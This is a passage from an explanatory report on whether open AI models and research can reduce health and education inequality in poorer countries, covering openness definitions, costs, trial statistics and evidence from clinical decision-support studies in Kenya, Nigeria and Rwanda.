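# Open AI research in healthcare, education and civic life: can it reduce inequality, and what is the evidence?

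## What do open AI research, public interest and inequality mean here?

Open AI research is work on artificial intelligence in which researchers publish their methods and results and, where they can, their data, code and trained models, so that other people can check the work and build on it. Its advocates expect it to help most in places that are short of doctors and teachers. Africa had 0.26 doctors per 1,000 people in 2022, according to Intelpoint's *Only 7 African nations meet the WHO's recommended doctor-to-population ratio*, which draws on World Health Organization (WHO) data. Sub-Saharan Africa probably has slightly fewer, since three of the seven countries that meet the WHO's recommendation are on the north coast. The average among the mostly rich member countries of the OECD is 3.9 per 1,000, according to the OECD's *Health at a Glance 2025* (2025).

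In education the usual measure is "learning poverty", which the World Bank and UNESCO's statistics institute define as being unable to read and understand a simple text by age ten. It counts out-of-school children as unable to read. In June 2022 a group of agencies estimated that 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries were in learning poverty. This was a rise of a third, which UNICEF's *70 per cent of 10-year-olds in 'learning poverty'* (2022) attributed to the pandemic. The estimate is more than four years old but still in use. The World Bank article *What happens when communities help children acquire foundational skills?* (Nannyonjo, 2026) gives "more than 70%".

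The African region has only 46% of the health workers it needs, yet 943,000 trained health workers there had no job in 2024, the Nigerian newspaper Leadership reported. These figures are not evidence that software would help. Where trained nurses are looking for work, the shortage is at least partly due to a lack of money for salaries, and an AI tool that costs money would compete for the same budget.

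### Degrees of openness

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's output is good. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can then run the model, so most disputes about openness are about who gets the weights.

People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes this service as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. This procedure may include several models and processing before and after them, so a researcher who gets different answers in January and March can't tell what changed. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights and enough code to run them, but may keep the training data secret. The developer of a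 fully open model also releases the training data and training code.

| Kind of model | What outsiders receive | What they can do with it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers, through a website or a programming interface | Ask questions and compare the answers | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 |
| Open-weight | The weights, and code to run them | Run the model on their own machines, study its insides, train it further | DeepSeek R1, Mistral's models |
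| Fully open | Weights, training data and training code | Look up what the model learned from, and try to rebuild it | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 |

The phrase "open source" causes trouble here, because people apply it to both of the lower rows. The Open Source Initiative, which keeps the standard definition of open-source software, accepts "sufficiently detailed" information about the training data in place of the data themselves. That choice is still contested, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). Finer scales exist too. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study, favour a framework that splits a release into 17 components, among them weights, test data and documentation, and looks at the licence on each. (A digital public good is open software, data, models or content that meets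 a recognised standard for openness, safeguards and contribution to development goals.)

A model whose weights can be downloaded is open-weight even when people use it through a paid website, as most DeepSeek users do. Research on a closed model can also be open. For example, a university team may publish the protocol, data and analysis code from a trial of a tutor that runs on a closed model. Others can then check the statistics, but they can't rerun the tutor once the owner retires the model.

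### Public interest is a separate matter

Public-interest AI is AI built or run mainly to benefit the public, whoever owns the underlying model. This definition is necessarily loose. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI projects, acknowledges that the public interest has no universally shared definition, and many theorists think people must settle what it means issue by issue. A narrower term, "public AI", covers models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) presents public AI as an alternative to open-source AI, so the two ideas differ even on who should own a model.

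Khan Academy, an American education charity, launched its tutor Khanmigo in 2023 for a public purpose but built it on GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI. OpenAI has since released a family of open-weight models, GPT-OSS, and Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA have released their own. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank, the economist Taboga (2026) interprets these releases as a business strategy in which a company gives away the model and keeps earning from the infrastructure, tools and customers around it. The weights are just as useful to a clinic either way, but a free download isn't evidence of a charitable aim or of a promise to keep releasing models.

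Specialists also seem to distinguish public benefit from openness. Stinckwich and colleagues surveyed 37 of them on what an AI system needs in order to be a digital public good, and the answers fell into two clusters, public benefit and free access with transparency. Those who rated "open-source" highly tended to rate public benefit slightly lower. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, and it concerns how experts understand the label rather than whether any system benefited people.

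### How openness is supposed to reduce inequality

Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the case for open models in medicine in *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity*. They argue that closed models widen gaps in health services through technological monopoly, high cost and data-privacy problems, and that open models can narrow those gaps because a hospital can run them locally, develop them further and control what it spends. They base this argument on a theory of how health services work, not on a trial. The broader case, across medicine, schools and civic life, is that an open release can help poorer communities through lower cost, local adaptation, outside checking and reuse by others, though any of these can fail.

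Cost has the most evidence, and that evidence is mixed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, the nearest closed competitor. Taboga notes that because anyone could host R1, the cost of renting chips limited its price. But openness doesn't guarantee a low price. In July 2026, running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, was due to release openly. The same tests cost $3,443 with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 with xAI's closed Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker model.

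Whether running a model on one's own machines (self-hosting) saves money depends on how much the model is used. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a paper about a conversational assistant with very heavy traffic, estimates that self-hosting would cost roughly $200,000 a year, against $6 million through a closed service. The estimate leaves out engineers' pay, but the paper argues that adding it would not close the gap. Engineers at a start-up report in *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) that a local model took over work worth $88 to $117 a month and cost $10 to $30 a month to run, but pulled staff away from other jobs. At very small scale, self-hosting can even cost more per question than a paid service, as *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) concedes while arguing for self-hosting. A single rural clinic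 is much closer in scale to the start-up than to the busy assistant. Any saving for the clinic would more likely come from a ministry or charity that hosts one model for hundreds of clinics, or from competition among companies that host open weights for a fee.

Open weights let local teams adapt a model to languages that developers of closed models may neglect because few paying customers speak them. The teams do this by fine-tuning, that is, by training the existing model further on examples from one task, field or language. A Cambodian official told Stinckwich and colleagues that an AI system without Khmer would be useless there. Open weights also allow offline use, which matters when only 27% of people in low-income countries are online, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). But a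 team can't adapt a model to Khmer if nobody has collected examples in the language or can pay people to do the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data also sometimes weakens a model's safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), so a health ministry that adapts a safe model has to test it again.

Tse and colleagues also argue that researchers with a model's weights can look for biases, compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour, and study its internal workings in ways a closed service doesn't permit. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, so this list of benefits comes partly from an interested party, though the framework also covers the risks frankly. How much outsiders can check depends on the degree of openness. Without the training data,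 they can't rule out that a model saw a medical exam's questions before passing it. Even with a fully open release, training involves enough randomness that a second run doesn't reproduce the first exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a small model built specifically to solve this problem. Openness only makes checking possible, and someone with the skill and funding still has to do it, preferably on patients or pupils like the ones who will use the system.

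The hope is that reuse lets a second country spend less than the first. "You can piggyback on what is already built," one developer told Stinckwich and colleagues. Another interviewee valued the community around a project more than its code, which suggests that reuse can fail when the people who understood the files move on, even if the files stay online. Licences can also limit reuse, since some open-weight releases restrict use or branding. If fifty health services build on one set of weights, they all inherit any flaw in it. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix reaches only those who install it, while the owner of a closed model can correct it for everybody at once.

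### The case for a cheap closed service

Even people who favour openness can object to this reasoning on the grounds that a cheap closed service would reach more people sooner. Taboga, who writes about markets rather than development, gives the best grounds for this objection. Users buy a service, and the weights are one part of it. One of Stinckwich and colleagues' interviewees said, "Most people don't care what model it is." The service also includes the software around the model, search, fast servers, support, and a contract with someone who is liable when things go wrong. Hospitals and public administrations need that contract, and downloading the weights doesn't provide one. Turning weights into a working service takes chips, machine-learning staff, testing and monitoring, and Taboga judges that only a small share of the organisations that buy AI can do this. Even Moonshot AI had to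 pause new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 because its servers couldn't meet demand.

The usage figures in Taboga's paper partly support each side. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American companies grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens. Their share of the traffic fell from 64% to 23% over the same period, so customers do switch when the price difference is large enough. But those customers are mostly software developers, and their choices are weak evidence of which kind of service would reach a school in Malawi first.

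The disagreement is partly about time. A school that adopts a free closed tutor benefits this term but risks the owner raising the price or withdrawing the model in three years, while a school that holds out for an open tutor in its own language may wait a long time. The disagreement is also partly factual. The usual trial compares a closed model with no model, which can show that AI helps but not whether openness does. To show that openness helps, researchers would have to compare open and closed versions of the same service, or show that the open release made possible something no closed service offered, such as support for a language, use in an offline clinic or a lower price.

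### Two kinds of inequality

Inequality between populations is the gap between, say, a poor country or district and a rich one, while inequality within a population is the gap between better-off and worse-off people in the same school, clinic area or country. The figures for doctors at the start of this section show inequality between populations but not within them. Health workers tend to cluster in cities, as Our World in Data cautions beside its physician data, so a village may be far worse off than its country's average.

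A programme can narrow the gap between two districts while widening the gap within one of them. Suppose half the pupils in a district are strong readers who score 60 out of 100 and half are weak readers who score 40, so the average is 50. A richer district nearby averages 70. The poorer district introduces an AI tutor, and a year later its strong readers score 75 and its weak readers 45, which raises its average to 60. The richer district still averages 70. Every pupil in the poorer district has improved, and the gap between the districts has fallen from 20 points to 10, but the gap between strong and weak readers in the poorer district has grown from 20 points to 30.

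This is plausible because pupils who already read well can ask a chatbot better questions and make more use of the answers, and they may be more likely to have a phone at home. Reasonable people with different values may disagree about whether the district should be pleased. But a study that reported only the rise in the average from 50 to 60 would leave out how the gains were distributed among pupils.

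### How to read the trials

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as classrooms or all the patients of one clinician. Researchers use this design when treating one person would also affect others. For example, a nurse who has seen AI advice about one patient will remember it when treating the next. The drawback is that pupils who share a teacher resemble each other, so each extra pupil in a class adds less information than a pupil from a new class would. With *m* pupils per class and a correlation *ρ* between classmates' scores, the effective sample size is the number of pupils divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Forty classes of 30 make 1,200 pupils, but if *ρ* is 0.1 they provide about as much information as 308 unrelated pupils. The number of clusters therefore usually matters more than the total number of people.

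The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a programme, whether or not they used it. If a school gives 100 pupils an online tutor, 40 log in and gain 10 points each, and the other 60 gain nothing, the effect is 4 points. This is the average gain per pupil that the school got for its money. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, because those who log in are often keener pupils who would have improved anyway.

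Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. On a test with an SD of 20 points, a gain of 4 points is 0.2 SD, which would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. But in a group of very similar pupils, with an SD of 10, the same 4-point gain is 0.4 SD, even though the pupils have learned the same amount.

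Medical trials often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If clinicians make an error in 30% of visits without AI and 20% with it, the odds are 0.43 and 0.25, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.58. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Errors fell by a third in this example, though readers often take 0.58 to mean that they fell by 42%. The two figures nearly agree when events are rare. An adjusted odds ratio also accounts for other differences between the groups, such as the patients' ages.

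Every such result is an estimate, and the confidence interval shows how precise it is. Researchers build a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. A gain of 0.2 SD with an interval from 0.05 to 0.35 is fairly good evidence of some benefit. The same gain with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5 is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a very large improvement, so it would be wrong to report it as "no effect". A result is compatible with no effect if its interval includes 0 for a difference in scores, or 1 for an odds ratio. Claims about inequality also need an interval for the difference between the groups' gains, which is usually wide. If a trial finds a clear gain for strong pupils and an uncertain one for weak pupils, that alone doesn't show that the strong pupils gained more.

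## Does AI advice improve care in understaffed clinics?

Much of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Kenya has few doctors, so most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes alone. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. Since February 2024, those at Penda have had an AI tool, AI Consult, that comments on their notes. Every version that researchers have evaluated ran on GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, so the Penda studies provide evidence about whether AI advice helps but not about whether openness does.

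### How AI Consult works

AI Consult is part of the electronic medical record, the program in which officers type their notes. In the first version an officer had to click a button to get comments. Eight months after the launch, officers were using it in 47% of visits, and some skipped it because they felt sure of the case, according to Obong'o and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. In January 2025 Penda brought in a version that runs by itself. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

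1. The officer fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on to the next.
2. The medical record sends everything typed so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers. It adds fixed instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant treatment guidelines and give examples of each kind of response.
3. In under three seconds, on average, GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.
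4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.
5. The officer changes the notes or leaves them as they are. After a change, the check runs again.

In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, one of the officers, described a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, which looked like a cold. Njeri got a yellow alert that his heart rate was high, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. GPT-4o worked only from the notes, so someone had to measure the heart rate and type it in, and Njeri had to recognise the sound.

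Penda put much of its effort into deciding when to interrupt the officer. The team first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history came up so often in testing that Penda loosened the rule for them, though missing vital signs still trigger a red alert. Penda also needed quick responses, so it passed over slower "reasoning" models. Korom and colleagues note that another model could easily replace GPT-4o. An open-weight model could too if it were fast and accurate enough, but none of the Penda studies tried one.

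### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other half and logged the alerts they would have seen. The study reports 39,849 visits overall, but the two groups in its analysis add up to 39,579.

To count errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. In the main period, from 1 March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

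The study's figures imply that the doctors who rated the visits found a treatment error in roughly 57% of those without AI and 49% of those with it. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups rather than create one, so it is not the main worry.

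A more serious concern is that the doctors saw only the officers' notes. An officer who examined a child's ears but didn't record it would score worse than one who did record it. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult when it rated the notes, while the doctors found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may have arisen because officers had learned to write notes that suit a language model.

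OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and another ten for Penda. Random assignment and blinded rating guard against some kinds of bias, but not against choosing a measure that suits the tool.

The tool did little at first: in February, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with an interval that included zero, and officers who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic to coach colleagues, and told officers how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at 40% without it. The 13% reduction in treatment errors is therefore the effect of the software and the management campaign together,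 and a clinic that bought only the software might get a reduction closer to 4%.

Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. An officer seeing patients back to back would see about 3.7 an hour instead of 4.6, a serious loss in a clinic where patients are waiting. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may have been partly due to officers getting used to the tool.

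About a week after their visit, 3.8% of patients seen with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The 2026 trial: no clear effect on patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial that tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The trial ran at all 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to AI Consult and 51 to the same medical record without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no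 role in the trial's design, analysis or writing. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

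Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the raw odds of failure were slightly higher with AI (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while NPR reports the 23% decrease. Both correctly add that the difference was not statistically significant.

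The likely explanation is that the two groups of patients came from different clinics. The researchers randomised officers, and those officers worked in different places and saw different numbers of people. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group. Pipeline supplied 90 and 585, and Kawangware 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman than at Pipeline whoever is on duty, the AI group starts with a handicap. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

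| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

AI advice cuts the treatment failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with AI because most of the patients treated with AI advice attended the clinic where treatment fails more often.

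The adjusted odds ratio comes from a statistical model that allows each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate, so it relies much more than the raw percentages do on comparisons within the same clinic. The raw percentages count every patient equally, and each group had only about 100 failures, so one busy officer with unusually many failures can noticeably change a group's total. The model attributes part of that excess to the officer. It can't compare an officer's results with and without AI, because each officer stayed in one group.

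The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it was the trial's main analysis and suits a design in which patients come in clusters. But it relies on a model to correct an imbalance left by the randomisation, and the article doesn't break the failures down by clinic, so readers can't see which clinics caused the reversal. In the 2025 study, where Penda split the officers evenly within each clinic, adjustment barely changed the result for diagnostic errors (from 16.0% to 16.8%). Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the common average.

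In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a modest benefit and no benefit are both plausible. The trial may have understated the effect. It began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for weeks and learned from it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits where the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they had begun to avoid the mistakes it flags. A configuration error also gave some officers in the comparison group access for a time.

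### Notes, prescriptions and costs

The panel also reviewed 2,000 sets of notes, and these ratings clearly favored care with AI. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI (interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). Completeness improved by a similar amount.

AI advice made no clear difference to most of the specific decisions the researchers examined. With AI, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% without it. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly change, nor did detection of malnutrition in young children.

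Diabetes was one exception. Officers with AI classed 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, against 54% without AI (odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o recognised some of these patients as already having the disease, which would move them out of the "at risk" category. But the number of diagnosed patients was almost the same with AI (32) as without (33), which gives this explanation little support. The difference may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. It may also have mattered little in practice, because officers tested only 5% to 6% of the patients they classed as at risk.

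GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, which would come to $16,000 a year for Penda's roughly 400,000 annual visits. This excludes the cost of engineers, medical record software and coaching. Patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics (interval $0.04 to $0.25), several times the model's cost. The researchers added this analysis afterwards and treat it cautiously.

The trial provides little evidence about which patients gained. Its planned subgroup comparisons showed no sign of a difference by age, type of condition or time of visit, and did not include income. Penda's patients live in cities and use private clinics, and insured patients made more than half of the visits in the 2025 study. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might help more in poorer clinics, because Penda's standards were already fairly high. Penda's earlier non-AI reminders had raised adherence to guidelines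 for some common conditions from 40% to over 90%. But the tool might equally help less in poorer clinics, since advice to order a test is useless where nobody can run it.

### Why officers did not follow good advice

The panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. It rated 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest. Yet officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, followed it in part in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in just 28% of cases.

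If those ratings are right, a better model alone would not have changed much, because the officers were already leaving good advice unused. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the 2025 rollout, which had coaches and rankings. Officers may have had reasons that weren't recorded in the notes, such as a medicine being out of stock or a patient who had already left. In the 2025 survey, one officer complained of repeatedly getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

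*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier review of the first, button-operated version, in which Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged GPT-4o's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). Some of the advice didn't account for local conditions. For example, GPT-4o flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The potentially harmful advice appeared in the officer's final notes in 58% of the 115 visits, while officers followed only 22% of the advice that would have reduced an existing risk.

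The 58% probably overstates how often officers adopted harmful advice, so it doesn't show that they prefer bad advice. The researchers audited the harmful cases that reviewers had classed as major and found that most involved omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who changes nothing in such a case counts as having adopted harmful advice. Follow-up found no patient who was worse off as a result.

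Green signals deserve as much attention as red ones, because an officer who sees a green tick may stop thinking about the case. In the 2025 study, doctors found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the last diagnosis check was green, and a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green. The rates were much higher for visits left in red, at 46% and 68%, so the colours are informative. The trial's 92% figure measures how often alerts were sound and doesn't count problems that triggered no alert.

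### Why better decisions may not show up as better health

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, told the University of Birmingham that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves. Better clinical reasoning seldom changes the outcome of such conditions. When a decision does matter, the benefit may appear long after day 14. Untreated high blood pressure causes damage over years, and an unnecessary course of antibiotics mostly harms other people by encouraging resistant bacteria. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, his fever might well have gone within two weeks, and his case could have counted as a success in the phone follow-up.

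Patients are sometimes more likely to seek care elsewhere after better treatment. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Presumably some patients came for an antibiotic and went elsewhere when they didn't get one. If so, any outcome measure that treats further visits as failures will misclassify some good decisions.

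A less comfortable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. The study involved community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma and often run rural clinics. A worker saw the patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a large language model. A doctor then examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

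The workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. Senior doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, much as the reviewers at Penda had, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add negative tests for the other two conditions. It didn't help them find more of the people who were ill.

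Two further results from Kano suggest why. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move a worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's as towards them, and workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful ones. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but too little to close much of the gap between worker and doctor, so incomplete notes were part of the problem but probably not the largest part.

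The Kano study doesn't overturn the results from Penda. Its tool was a prototype, its workers had less clinical training than Penda's officers, and they said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor. But it shows that reviewers can prefer AI-assisted notes when the patient's own doctor sees no gain, and both Penda studies relied on notes to measure the quality of decisions. The evidence for adding staff is stronger. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023) in which posting one additional doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved patients' outcomes, though this costs far more than four cents a visit.

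### How large a trial would have to be

The Penda trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A smaller benefit needs many more, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard formula for unrelated patients in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

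The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial team also multiplied by 1.5 to account for clustering by officer and allowed for losing 10% of patients. On those assumptions the totals for both groups are roughly these:

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients needed | Officers needed, at 90 patients each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% (a half) | 7,700 | 86 |
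| 2% to 1.5% (a quarter) | 36,000 | 400 |
| 2% to 1.8% (a tenth) | 244,000 | 2,700 |

The team aimed for 9,000 patients, slightly more than the number in the first row. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, which is between the numbers in the second and third rows. The trial had only 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and simulations suggested that detecting a difference in those outcomes would also take more than 100,000 patients.

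Running the same trial for longer would not solve this. A multiplier of 1.5 at 90 patients per officer implies a correlation of about 0.0056 between the outcomes of patients who see the same officer. At that correlation, 50 officers cannot provide more information than about 8,900 independent patients would, however many people they see. Detecting a fall of a quarter takes about 10,800 independent patients in each group. A conclusive trial would need several networks like Penda, or a health ministry willing to introduce the tool district by district in random order.

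It would be cheaper to study only patients for whom bad outcomes are common, such as people with uncontrolled blood pressure, and measure only their blood pressure. Agweyu and colleagues object that no single disease captures the value of a tool meant for every kind of patient. Their objection is reasonable, but a ministry might find a clear result on blood pressure more useful than another uncertain one covering all conditions.

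### Written answers for health workers in Rwanda

Many people in poor countries get their first advice from a community health worker who has much narrower training than a clinical officer. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 such workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical cases. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 questions. Local general practitioners and senior nurses then wrote answers, as did three closed models (Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o and o3-mini) and two open-weight models (DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B).

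Six senior Rwandan doctors rated the answers to 506 of the questions on 11 points, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and fit with local conditions. In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 out of 5, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B 3.99. All five scored higher than the local clinicians, and Gemini 2 Flash outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The two lowest-scoring models were the open-weight ones, but five models are too few to attribute the gap to openness, and they also differ in age and size.

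The clinicians' answers were short, and the raters seem to have favoured the models' long, structured ones. General practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. A busy health worker might prefer the shorter answer. The study did not test whether health workers would understand the advice or act on it, or whether patients would recover, and the Penda trial shows that good advice can fail to make patients healthier. The Rwandan scores are therefore best read as evidence that the models answer well enough to be worth trying.

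The models' scores fell by only 0.15 points on average when the researchers asked the questions in Kinyarwanda instead of English, and the models still beat the clinicians. This average leaves out Meditron-70B, an open model whose Kinyarwanda output was unusable. Answers in Kinyarwanda also used about 30% more tokens, so the same advice costs more for Kinyarwanda speakers, but the amounts are tiny, at $0.0044 per answer compared with $0.0035 in English. The researchers paid general practitioners $5.43 per answer and nurses $3.80, which they think is more than a regular service would pay.

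Checking the answers is the expensive part, since raters received $9.17 per question. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each asked one question every working day, having people check the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the raters' fee. They conclude that a national service would need automated checks, which researchers have yet to develop and validate for this use.

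## What have openly released models done in real health services?

The Rwandan study compared written answers that no patient acted on. In Kenya, a free text-message service called PROMPTS sends AI-written answers to pregnant women and new mothers every day. Jacaranda Health, the charity that runs it, built its language model on open-weight models. PROMPTS had reached 4.4 million mothers in Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania by 20 November 2026, according to the charity's figures reported in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026).

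PROMPTS began as a way to send appointment reminders. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that mothers replied with questions, such as whether they could eat avocados or whether swelling was normal. At first, one person answered up to 100 questions a day. The service was receiving about 12,000 a day by February 2025 and 15,000 by September 2026.

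### From a question to an answer

A woman usually joins at an antenatal visit to a public clinic and can then text a question from any phone. Software labels each question by topic and urgency. AWS (2025), the Amazon division that supplies the service's computing, describes a mother with a previous stillbirth who wrote that she had severe headaches and blurred vision. Both can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a life-threatening complication involving high blood pressure. The software marked her question as urgent, as it now does with about 7% of messages. Urgent messages skip the language model and go into a separate queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. Helpdesk staff told this woman to seek care immediately. She went to hospital and gave birth to a healthy baby a few weeks later.

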